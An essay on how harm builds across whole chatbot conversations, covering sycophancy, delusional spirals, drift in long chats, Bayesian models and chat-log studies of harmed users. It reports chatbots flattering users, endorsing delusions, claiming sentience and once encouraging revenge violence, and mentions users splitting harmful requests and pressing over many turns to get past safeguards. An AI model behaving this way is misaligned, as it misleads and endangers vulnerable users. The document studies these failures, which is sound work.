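# Attributing harm to whole conversations when no single reply is objectionable

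## What does it mean for a conversation to do harm when no single reply does?

Some of the harms that people link to chatbots can't be traced to any one bad answer. A user talks with a chatbot for days or weeks and comes away with a false belief or a ruinous decision, yet a reader who checks the transcript message by message finds nothing objectionable. The problem drew wide attention in 2025, when newspapers reported on users who had become deluded or suicidal during long exchanges. Such harm is awkward for safety testers because most tests grade a model's answer to a single harmful prompt, as Salmani and Lewis (2026) note in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. People also tend to conflate whether the conversation caused the harm, which parts of it contributed, and who should answer for it.

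In an invented case, an office manager at a hospital asks a chatbot whether she should sell ready meals to staff on night shifts. The chatbot answers that night staff do have few places to eat, and that before spending money she should find out how many people would pay, what each meal would cost her and which permits she needs. When she asks for a name and a price list, it provides both and notes that the prices are guesses. She reports that six colleagues have promised to buy, and the chatbot calls this an encouraging sign and suggests a two-week trial. Two days later she opens a new session and asks what she would earn if forty customers joined every month. The chatbot does the arithmetic correctly and points out that the forty is her own assumption. She writes that her husband has doubts and that this hurts, and the chatbot offers sympathy and helps her set out the plan for him. Then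 she writes that she cannot fit the trial around her job, and the chatbot lists the advantages and drawbacks of going part-time, taking unpaid leave and resigning. She decides to resign and asks for a letter, which the chatbot writes, reminding her to check her notice period. She hands it in the next morning and never runs the trial. By the summer she has eleven customers and no savings.

Each of the fourteen messages in this exchange, hers or the chatbot's, is a turn, and the chatbot's seven turns are also called replies. The ordered sequence of turns across both sessions is the trajectory. The language model behind the chatbot produces each reply from its context, the text containing the developer's instructions and the turns so far in that session. Many chatbots also have a stored memory, made up of notes that the system saves from one session and adds to the context of later ones. In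 her second session, the context might have held nothing from the first except a note that the user is planning a meal business for night staff, and that note might have left out the open question about demand.

A reviewer who reads the seven replies one at a time will pass them all. The opening answer is balanced, and the forecast includes the assumption behind it. People ask for resignation letters every day, and a chatbot that required proof of savings before writing one would be of little use. The problem is visible only across the whole sequence. Each reply started from the user's latest message, which was a little closer to quitting than the one before. The chatbot had said at the outset that demand should be checked, but nobody checked it, and by the sixth reply the discussion had moved on to ways of leaving the job.

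Requests like hers are common. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an analysis of about 639,000 conversations with the company's chatbot Claude, roughly 6% were requests for personal guidance, and 26% of those concerned work and careers. Anthropic was looking for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user regardless of the merits. One of its examples is a chatbot agreeing that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". No reply to the office manager is that crude, but sycophancy is a tendency, which is seen over many replies. An impartial adviser might have given any one of the encouraging answers, but is less likely to have given a long run of them.

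If the exchange had fed a false belief about the world, and not just an untested plan, it would have been a delusional spiral, a conversation in which the user and chatbot reinforce such a belief over time. A spiral can form without anyone intending it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model of such spirals in which the chatbot isn't trying to convince the user of anything and only validates each statement as it comes.

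The reviewer is often an LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) that scores or labels messages or conversations. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) describes such judges as the primary way to evaluate safety at scale. Researchers decide how much of the conversation a judge sees. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) had 391,562 messages to label, and gave their judge each message together with the three before it. For the resignation letter, a window of that size includes the list of options and the complaint about the trial, but not the warning about demand. A turn-level score is a judgement of one reply with little or none of the earlier conversation in view, while a conversation-level score is a judgement of the trajectory as a whole.

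### Four patterns

Talk of harm that "emerges over time" covers at least four different things, and small changes to the example separate them.

In **accumulation**, every reply would be harmless in any context, but the effects add up. The name, the price list, the forecast and the sympathy each made the business a little more real to the office manager. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) describe a mechanism of this kind. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. They argue that single instances may seem innocuous, but someone who acts on a distorted belief ends up in circumstances that reflect the distortion, and makes her next decision in those circumstances. The argument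 is plausible, but they could not test it with their data because privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts and kept them from following anyone from one conversation to the next.

In cases of **hidden context**, a reply looks harmless only because the reviewer cannot see the history. Suppose the office manager had told the chatbot a month earlier that she had bipolar disorder and had quit a job to start a company during her last manic episode. The resignation letter would be identical, but writing it without first asking her a question would be careless. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with invented user profiles. An LLM judge scored the same financial and health advice twice, once for a generic user and once for one described in a profile. For highly vulnerable users, the score fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe")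 on a seven-point scale.

Real conversations give a similar result. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An LLM judge twice scored the replies in 5,657 health conversations with usable history, first with only the last five exchanges and then with a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. About a quarter of the conversations that passed the first scoring were rated high-risk in the second, while only 5.6% to 9.9% of those first flagged were no longer rated high-risk. Ratings changed most for fitness advice, since fasting or heavy lifting carries little risk for a healthy adult but a serious one for someone with an ulcer or a recent operation.

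A model produced these risk ratings, and nobody observed whether the users came to harm. The figure of one in four may be too low, because Alloula and colleagues found that judges seldom change their verdict when the context conflicts with what they were inclined to conclude. It may also be too high, because a judge that sees a list of ailments might become cautious without good reason.

In the high-risk cases that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the chatbot usually had the relevant facts somewhere in its history, but it used them to adjust its tone and content without changing its safety behaviour. Stored memory is therefore not enough by itself. OpenAI has since added a separate feature to ChatGPT called "safety summaries". OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes these as short notes on earlier signs of danger that the system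 keeps for a limited time and uses only when a serious safety concern arises.

**Drift** is a change in the chatbot's behaviour as the conversation grows longer, and in the cases that matter here the late replies are plainly bad. Suppose the office manager goes on for another sixty messages, and the chatbot ends up telling her that her employer is holding her back and she should walk out tonight. Anyone who reads that reply alone will object to it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studies persona drift, in which a model slips out of its usual assistant character into harmful or bizarre behaviour. Emotionally vulnerable users and questions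 about the model's own workings often set it off. In one test conversation, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts while talking with a simulated user in distress, played by another language model.

Tests that stop at the first reply miss drift almost by definition. In *FIGS* (2026), a sycophancy test with five user messages per conversation, 91–96% of the failures that the researchers could trace to a particular reply came after the first one, for every model tested. This is less dramatic than it looks, because 80% would come after the first reply if failures were spread evenly over all five. The simulated pressure also increases from message to message, so the length of the conversation is not the only thing that changes. Still, testers can fix the problem simply by checking the later replies too.

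**Omission** is the hardest of the four to see. Suppose the office manager never asks for an opinion. She asks for a logo, a spreadsheet, a menu and finally a letter, and the chatbot produces each one competently and without praise. A friend helping with all this would at some point have asked whether anyone had paid for a meal, but the chatbot never does. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) put personas in high-risk situations into conversation with the companion chatbot Replika, and found that only 3.3% of replies redirected the conversation and 1.4% rejected something or set a boundary. We can't tell from these figures at which reply the chatbot should have changed course. It may have done so rarely partly because of how the models work. Anthropic found that Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already written, and compared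 turning it around mid-conversation to steering a ship that is already moving.

Strictly speaking, only accumulation and omission do harm without an objectionable reply. With hidden context, anyone who knows the history can identify a bad reply, and with drift, anyone who reads far enough can. A sceptic may answer that even accumulation and omission don't qualify, because a demanding reviewer with the full transcript can always fault some reply, for example by saying that the chatbot should have mentioned the missing trial before it wrote the letter. But the same complaint applies to the forecast, the advice about the husband and the list of options, and a chatbot that always satisfied it would repeat the warning in every reply. The reviewer can reasonably expect the warning to come up again at some point, but that is a requirement on the whole conversation, and no single reply violates it.

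Actual transcripts mix the patterns. The office manager's exchange, as first described, involves both accumulation and omission. Distinguishing the patterns matters mainly because people often offer evidence for one as evidence for another.

### Cause, contribution, responsibility and blame

Fitting one of these patterns does not by itself show that a conversation did harm. Saying that the conversation caused the resignation ordinarily means that she would have kept her job without it. But she may have disliked the hospital for years, and a transcript records only what happened, not what would have happened had some part of the conversation been different. Anthropic acknowledges that its own transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the person would have asked instead. Sharma and colleagues likewise measured mainly the *potential* for disempowerment, because the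 user's values and later actions seldom appear in the chat.

A part of the conversation **contributed** if it was one of the things that together brought about the outcome. The forecast may have contributed, and so may the colleagues' promises and the user's own decision to skip the trial. Contribution is a weaker claim than causation in the sense just given, because the forecast could have contributed even though she might well have resigned without it. Several replies can also each contribute when none of them was decisive.

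The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates **responsibility** from causation with two cases. A young child can cause an outcome without having the capacities that moral responsibility requires. A person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has caused it, but if she had no reason to expect an explosion, her moral responsibility, or at least her **blameworthiness**, is in doubt. Blame requires wrong or bad conduct as well as a link between the person and the outcome, and an excuse such as blameless ignorance can defeat the charge.

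When computers are involved, attention usually turns to the people who build and run them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions: a causal connection to the outcome with some control over it, the ability to know and consider the likely consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. The knowledge condition applies differently to the four patterns. After OpenAI's public statement of August 2025, a developer would find it hard to claim ignorance of drift. A developer could more plausibly claim ignorance of accumulation, since inspecting every reply might have revealed nothing to correct.

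The same entry describes the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of saying who was responsible for what when many people contributed. Its classic example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and the investigators found it hard to blame a single person. The comparison with chatbots is limited because each of those contributions was itself a fault, whereas when harm accumulates over a conversation, no single reply is at fault.

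### Users who split a request on purpose

A user can also plan a harmful conversation so that every reply in it looks innocent. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon may ask for them in pieces, each ordinary chemistry or engineering, and combine them afterwards. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this general kind of danger when it warns that a message may seem harmless alone while the pattern within or across conversations suggests something worse. Other hostile users persist with a harmful request. When Salmani and Lewis had a second model press such a request over about a hundred turns, the share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the start to 15–44% at the end.

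Such cases look like the office manager's in a transcript but differ from it in almost everything that matters for attribution. The deliberate user supplies the aim, the victims are usually other people, and the chatbot fails to detect an intention that was there from the start. The office manager had no such intention, and she was the one harmed. From here on, the questions of cause and responsibility concern unsuspecting users like her, who need not be passive. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of guidance conversations in which the user pushed back against Claude, compared with 9% of those without pushback. A person who argues until she gets the reassurance she wants has helped to shape the conversation without any idea of where it leads.

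## How can acceptable replies add up to a false belief?

Chandra and colleagues built a model to test whether a user has to reason badly to talk herself into a false belief with a chatbot's help. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that after each reply she changes her confidence exactly as much as probability theory prescribes. She has no desire for flattery and no preferred answer. If even she can become certain of a falsehood, then carelessness and illness are not needed to explain how it happens.

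### One round of conversation

The conversation is about a single yes-or-no question. In the paper's example, the user wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. They are in fact safe, and she starts undecided, at 50%. Every round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, which the simulation picks at random in proportion to her current belief. At 70% confidence that vaccines are dangerous, she says so seven times out of ten.
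2. The bot draws two pieces of data, which the paper compares to the day's headlines. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The bot picks what to report. An impartial reply passes on one of the two headlines at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever will most raise the user's confidence in the opinion she has just voiced.
4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

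The bot doesn't know the right answer. A parameter, π, sets how often it replies sycophantically, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). Chandra and colleagues raised π in steps of 0.1 and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user ever reached 99% confidence in the false answer.

They paired two kinds of sycophantic bot with two kinds of user. The hallucinating bot can invent a headline, while the factual bot can only choose between the two real ones. The naive user assumes every reply is impartial. The informed user knows the bot may be sycophantic and estimates how often it is while deciding what she believes about vaccines.

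| | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| **Hallucinating bot** | More spirals than with an impartial bot at every π from 0.1 up; half of all conversations at π = 1 | Far fewer spirals; above the impartial level for π between 0.1 and 0.5, then declining |
| **Factual bot** | Fewer than with the hallucinating bot, but above the impartial level from π = 0.1 and rising | Fewer than with a naive user, but above the impartial level from π = 0.2 |

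The figure is one half because at π = 1 the hallucinating bot ignores the facts completely, so the true and false answers are equally likely to win. To separate the effects of flattery and invention, the researchers also ran a bot that made up headlines at random, whatever the user had said. It too misled naive users, but less often than the sycophantic bot at every setting, because its errors didn't follow the user's opinions and so didn't build on one another.

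Informed users did better because they learned to distrust a bot that agreed with them too often. They could detect a hallucinating bot's sycophancy when it was extreme, which is why spirals became rarer at high π. The factual bot's sycophancy was harder to detect, and it misled informed users more often than the hallucinating bot did. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting among real data leaves fainter statistical traces than making data up.

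### A bot that says only true things

The factual bot is a formal case of harm without an objectionable reply. A fact-checker could find nothing to correct in any of its hundred replies, and an impartial bot might have sent any one of them. The only fault is in how the replies correlate with what the user said just before each one.

The paper's settings are simple enough to work through by hand. I calculated the figures in the rest of this subsection from those settings, so they are not the paper's own results.

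A headline suggesting danger is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (3/5 against 2/5), so each one multiplies the naive user's odds on "dangerous" by 1.5. Each reassuring headline divides them by 1.5. If she starts from even odds, she needs twelve more alarming replies than reassuring ones to become more than 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, because 1.5¹² is about 130, and odds of 130 to 1 are a probability of 99.2%.

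An impartial bot sends an alarming headline 40% of the time, so the user's belief tends to move towards the truth. An unlucky run of headlines can still make her 99% confident in the wrong conclusion, but this happens to fewer than 1% of users.

Now let the bot be factual and fully sycophantic. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, it sends an alarming headline whenever at least one of its two is alarming. The chance of that is 1 − (3/5)², or 64%. If she says they are safe, it sends an alarming headline only when it has nothing else, and the chance of that is (2/5)², or 16%. What she hears therefore depends on what she already believes:

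| Her belief that vaccines are dangerous | Alarming replies, impartial bot | Alarming replies, sycophantic factual bot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 21% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 71% | 40% | 50% |
| 90% | 40% | 59% |
| 99% | 40% | 64% |

At the start, the two bots are indistinguishable on average, but they differ once chance has pushed the user to one side. When the user is more than about 71% confident in the falsehood, alarming replies become more common than reassuring ones, and the user's belief drifts towards the falsehood on average. Three more alarming replies than reassuring ones are enough to move an undecided user past that point. If the conversation can go on indefinitely, about 15% of users end up 99% confident in the false answer, roughly twenty times as many as with the impartial bot.

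Real chatbots are not sycophantic all the time. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate π at 50–70% for leading models, based on earlier measurements. At 70% the turning point rises to a belief of about 80%, and at 50% to about 92%. Below 42% there is no turning point, and beliefs drift toward the truth on average, however deluded the user already is. Sycophancy still causes additional spirals in this range, because it weakens the drift that would otherwise bring an unlucky user back.

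A reviewer with the full transcript could detect the selection only by counting how often the bot agrees with the user. An impartial bot agrees 40% of the time when she is wrong and 60% when she is right. For the fully sycophantic factual bot, those rates are 64% and 84%.

### Theories of mutual feedback

In this model only the user changes, since the bot is equally sycophantic in every round and has no memory of what it said before. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which both sides shift, called bidirectional belief amplification. People give extra weight to information that fits what they already think, and they readily believe that a fluent, friendly chatbot understands. The chatbot, trained to give answers that human raters liked, validates the user's belief. The user then states it more strongly, and that message becomes part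 of the context for the next reply, which therefore starts from a more extreme position. The researchers expect the greatest risk among people who form confident beliefs on little evidence, as some people with psychosis do, and among isolated people who have nobody to contradict them.

As a proof of concept, Dohnány and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4o-mini talk to each other for ten turns, one playing a user who suspects that colleagues left her out of lunch on purpose. Across 300 conversations, paranoia in either side's messages predicted paranoia in the other's next message, about equally strongly in both directions. The setup limits what this result shows, because the researchers had told the chatbot to adopt one of six manners, some of which encouraged paranoia, and a third copy of the same model rated the results. The experiment shows that GPT-4o-mini picks up paranoia from the text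 in its context. The researchers acknowledge that it can reveal little about human minds, and they call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

The title refers to *folie à deux*, an old psychiatric term for a delusion that passes from one person to another close to them. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that in the classic cases the person who passes on the delusion has a genuine psychosis, which a chatbot can't have, and that the comparison is more figurative than accurate. Dohnány and colleagues partly anticipated this by using "belief" for chatbots only as shorthand for playing the part of someone who has one, and the loop itself doesn't depend on the analogy.

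Later work turns the loop into equations. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, track a quantity *H*, the logarithm of the user's odds on the false belief. It is zero when she is undecided and positive when she leans towards the falsehood. If she has no initial tilt either way, it changes over time according to

d*H*/d*t* = *aH* − 2*r* sinh *H*

The term *aH* is the feedback, and its strength *a* is how much the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how much she likes to be flattered. The other term is her own tendency to drift back to neutral, with strength *r*. When *H* is small, sinh *H* is nearly equal to *H*, so the right-hand side is about (*a* − 2*r*)*H*. A passing suspicion therefore fades if *a* is less than 2*r* and grows if *a* is greater. If it grows, she settles into one of two stable states, one deluded and one correct, and only strong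 outside evidence will move her. A factual bot that picks its evidence to suit her adds another term proportional to *H*, which has the same effect as a larger *a*. The model predicts a sudden change, whereas the Bayesian model predicts a gradual rise in risk. But it contains no human data, and nobody can tell which users are above the threshold until *a* and *r* are measured in real users.

The same researchers point out that all such models leave out other people. In *Teacher Knows It Best*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) connect many users in a social network and find that a few well-connected members who learn the truth can lead the rest to abandon a shared false belief. This result depends much on their assumption that these "teachers" move steadily towards the truth and ignore everyone else. The omission is still important, because the office manager's husband had doubts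 and a model with only two parties leaves him out.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a model of mutual influence to the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. The model estimates how much a delusional message from the user or the chatbot raises the odds of further delusional messages from each of them, and how quickly that effect fades. A version with influence in both directions fitted far better than one in which the chatbot had no effect on the user. The user's influence on the chatbot was strong but brief, while the chatbot's influence on the user was weaker but lasted longer. The largest cumulative effect was of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones, which the Bayesian model does not include. Mehta and colleagues consider such patterns in time necessary but not sufficient for causation. A sleepless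 night or a new topic, for example, could make both parties' messages more delusional without either affecting the other.

### Do people behave like the simulated user?

The naive user in the Bayesian model is "ideal" only in that she calculates perfectly. She starts from a false premise, that the bot picks its facts at random. The informed user doesn't make this mistake, and a Bayesian with a correct picture of her source can't be fooled often. If she starts undecided, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false answer is at most about 1 in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible (author's calculation, from a standard bound on likelihood ratios). Large numbers of spirals therefore require users who fail to discount what a sycophantic bot tells them. Experiments are needed to find out whether people do discount it.

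*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports the closest experimental counterpart to the factual bot. In the experiment, 557 people tried to work out a hidden rule from examples, starting with the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was "three even numbers", but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". After each guess, a chatbot supplied another sequence that obeyed the true rule. In one condition it chose sequences that also fitted the guess, such as 8-10-12, and in another it chose them at random. With the fitting examples, 8.4% of participants found the rule and average confidence rose by 9.5 points on a 100-point scale. With the random ones, 29.5% found it and confidence fell by 57 points. An ordinary chatbot with no instructions about which examples to choose did no better than the one that chose fitting examples.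 With the ordinary chatbot, 5.9% found the rule and confidence rose by 5.4 points.

Every example in the fitting condition was correct, but the participants still became surer of a wrong answer. This supports the central mechanism, though the test was only three rounds of an abstract puzzle in which nobody had a stake. The participants' guesses were also too narrow rather than delusional. Batista and Griffiths say it is not yet known whether the mechanism works the same way for deeply held beliefs.

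True statements can also mislead people about more serious matters. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot instructed to argue for it. With standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, belief still rose by 4.55 points, although automated fact-checking rated only 5.9% of the model's claims as false. They call this paltering, the use of truthful statements to create a false impression, and distinguish the local truth of each claim from the global truth of the conclusion.

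The experiment is an imperfect test of sycophancy because its chatbot had a goal, unlike the one in the Bayesian model. The results also give some reason to doubt that induced beliefs are hard to shift. In the two experiments with unconstrained versions of GPT-4o, a follow-up conversation that corrected the false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. But correcting a belief straight after one short chat is much easier than undoing weeks of mutual reinforcement.

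*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the assumption that users are naive. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, including how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. They first said which way they leaned, then either talked to a chatbot or decided without one. The chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measures, and on average 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it. Instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic weakened this effect, but still didn't push people further apart than having no chat. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result beforehand, 82% expected the chatbot to drive people apart.

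Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery, discount it, and learn from what is left. Sycophancy would then distort judgement when it exceeds what people are used to, or when they don't know to expect it. Consistent with this, the chatbot did less to bring people's views together when they used AI less than once a week. These infrequent users roughly resemble naive users who don't expect flattery, while most participants were closer to informed users who do. But the conversations lasted about three minutes and contained about nine messages, which left almost no time for a feedback loop in which users return with a stronger belief and have it confirmed again.

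*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) shows that longer experiments are possible. It randomly assigned 1,400 adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve sessions over three weeks. The study tracked how participants felt about the AI and about other people, and what they did with the advice. A study of that length that measured the accuracy of participants' beliefs would test the Bayesian model much more directly.

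### Possibility and frequency

A simulation can show that a set of assumptions is enough to produce an outcome. The percentages it yields depend on its settings, which Chandra and colleagues say they chose arbitrarily, within what seemed plausible. Two of those settings strongly affect the results. The figures for both are again the author's calculation, for a naive user and a fully sycophantic factual bot.

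The user starts at 50% belief in the falsehood, which fits someone unsure about vaccines better than someone who will later believe she is trapped in a false universe. If she starts at 10%, her chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood drops from 15% to about 1 in 2,200. That is lower than the 1 in 1,000 for an impartial bot, because the sycophantic bot spends the early rounds confirming the true belief that she usually voices. Chandra and colleagues report that a different starting belief changes the overall rates but not the ranking of the conditions, but that can't hold for a starting point this low. For an outlandish idea, then, something else has to bring the user's belief near 50% before selective agreement can make her confident in it.

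The other setting has the opposite effect. The simulated user voices each opinion in proportion to her belief, so even when she is 70% sure of one view, she argues the other side three times in ten and gets confirmation for it. Many people would keep stating the view they find more likely. If she does that, the turning point falls from 71% to 50%, and the share of undecided users who end up deluded rises from 15% to about 27%.

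Replacing the equations with language models makes the conversations more lifelike but does not remove this limit. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from real people's Reddit posting histories and ran 34-turn conversations. Delusion-related language increased for simulated users based on people who had often posted in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices, and stayed level or declined for the others. The researchers say they make no clinical claim. Each simulated user is a language model imitating five of a person's posts, and it may follow a chatbot's lead more or less readily than that person would.

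## What do the chat logs of harmed users show?

Simulated users only approximate how people react to a chatbot, so the messages of people who were harmed are valuable evidence. Moore and colleagues obtained the chat logs of 19 people who had shown signs of delusion while using chatbots. Mehta and colleagues fitted their model of mutual influence to the same logs. Some participants answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and asked for volunteers who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people who report emotional harm from AI. Journalists referred a few whose stories they had already investigated. The researchers excluded logs that weren't in English, that they couldn't convert into usable text, or that showed no sign of delusions.

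The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067. One participant accounts for 31% of the messages, while five others contributed one conversation each. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

Nine logs involve pseudoscientific theories and nine involve the belief that the AI is sentient. One user, misled by the chatbot's faulty explanation of physics, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another began by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

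### How the researchers labelled the messages

The team read samples of the logs and listed 53 things a message might do, which they call codes and later reduced to 28. Each code applies either to the user's messages or to the chatbot's, and the 28 cover sycophancy, delusional content, the relationship between user and chatbot, the user's mental health, and self-harm or violence. Sycophancy, for example, has separate codes for praising the user, claiming that the user's ideas have historic or cosmic importance, and explaining away contrary evidence.

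An LLM judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored every message from 0 to 10 on each code that applied to it. The threshold for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for some, including those on self-harm and violence. The judge's instructions were to score the target message and use the three before it only to clear up ambiguity, so the results are turn-level scores and can't capture omissions.

To check the labels, three members of the team rated each of 560 messages, 20 for every code. Half were messages the judge had flagged and half were random. The judge agreed with the human majority on 77.9% of the messages. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.566, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human raters agreed with each other only slightly more, with 0.613 on a similar measure.

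The judge's errors were mostly false alarms. It missed 8 of the 191 messages to which the majority applied the code, but flagged 116 of the 369 to which they did not. Among the random messages alone, the judge applied a code 49 times and the majority 25 times. The frequencies it produced are therefore probably too high overall, but some codes are much more reliable than others:

| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages, average participant | Flagged messages confirmed by human majority |
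|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Used metaphysical themes, such as awakening | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Claimed grand significance for the user or the ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresented its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

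More than 70% of the chatbots' messages matched at least one sycophancy code. The introduction to the March 2026 text gives "more than 80%", but Moore and colleagues use the lower figure in their results and in a later summary. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages, about half the rate at which the chatbots endorsed delusions. The difference doesn't show that the delusions started with the chatbots, because a long reply has more room for a delusional statement than a short question does.

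### Romance and the length of conversations

Fifteen of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot at least five times. After such a message, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as it did after other messages.

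Moore and colleagues' regression shows little more than that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. It compares messages at the same relative position, for example halfway through a conversation, where the number of messages remaining is half the total. Moore and colleagues suggest that romance may have kept people talking, but long conversations may also give affection time to develop. Users who are lonely to begin with might also be more likely both to express affection and to talk for longer.

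### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Because these messages are so sensitive, two researchers checked by hand every user message that the judge had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages and 82 of 133 violent ones. They then looked at what the chatbot did within the next three messages:

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal messages | After violent messages |
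|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings behind the message | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the act | 9.9% | 33.3% |

One passage in the March text gives the figure for encouragement of violence as 17%. This seems to be a mix-up with the 16.7% for discouragement, since the later summary lists encouragement at 33.3%.

Even so, one in three is a shaky estimate. Only two users sent five or more of the violent messages, so the figure mostly reflects how chatbots responded to those two. The hand check also covered only the users' messages. Human raters confirmed just 3 of the 10 sampled replies that the judge had flagged as facilitating violence, and 3 of 10 for self-harm. At least one reply clearly facilitated violence, however. A user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot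 suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted to, take revenge with her at his side.

### How often was no reply objectionable?

No reviewer would pass that message, and many others in the logs are nearly as bad. How many count as objectionable depends on the standard:

| A reply is objectionable if it | Share of chatbot messages | Logs with at least five such replies |
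|---|---|---|
| encourages or facilitates self-harm or violence | about 0.1% | 5 of 19 (self-harm), 6 of 19 (violence) |
| endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 19 of 19 |
| is sycophantic in any way | more than 70% | 19 of 19 |

The first standard resembles a safety filter that flags only dangerous instructions or incitement. It would pass about 999 replies in every 1,000, and at least eight of the 19 logs contain fewer than five replies of either kind. By this standard, harm without an objectionable reply would look common. The last standard is too strict to be useful. The codebook's examples of sycophantic praise include telling users that they are on the right track, which good tutors often do.

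Endorsing a delusion is the most reasonable of the three. The code requires apparent belief in something impossible or wildly implausible, and excludes fiction, jokes and common religious beliefs. When a chatbot tells someone, "You birthed the age of conscious emergence," a reviewer can object without reading the earlier messages. The boundary is still unclear, since the three human raters all agreed on only 14 of the 20 messages they checked for this code.

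By this standard, each of the 19 logs contains at least one objectionable reply. Someone who read ten randomly chosen replies from a log with the average rate of delusion-endorsing replies would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one (author's calculation). Reviewing replies one at a time would therefore have exposed the problem for most of these users, so the logs are weak evidence that such harm is invisible in single replies.

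These logs are also a poor place to look for harm that occurs without objectionable replies. The researchers excluded logs that showed no delusions, so the office manager's conversations would not have qualified. She might never have volunteered them either, because people are more likely to blame a chatbot if it said something outrageous. Such a sample can show that harm often comes with bad replies, but it can't be used to estimate how often harm occurs without them.

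Totals for a whole log also don't show how the conversation got to the first bad reply. One participant was writing a screenplay and had the chatbot play a recurring character. The user grew attached to the character and developed romantic feelings for the chatbot after it produced love letters. Love letters are an ordinary request for a screenplay, and a reviewer might well have passed the early ones. If dozens of harmless replies helped to create the attachment, then accumulation preceded the objectionable replies. Mehta and colleagues plan to release the labels for every message without the text. If the release preserves the order of the messages, other researchers could measure how long each conversation ran before the chatbot first endorsed a delusion.

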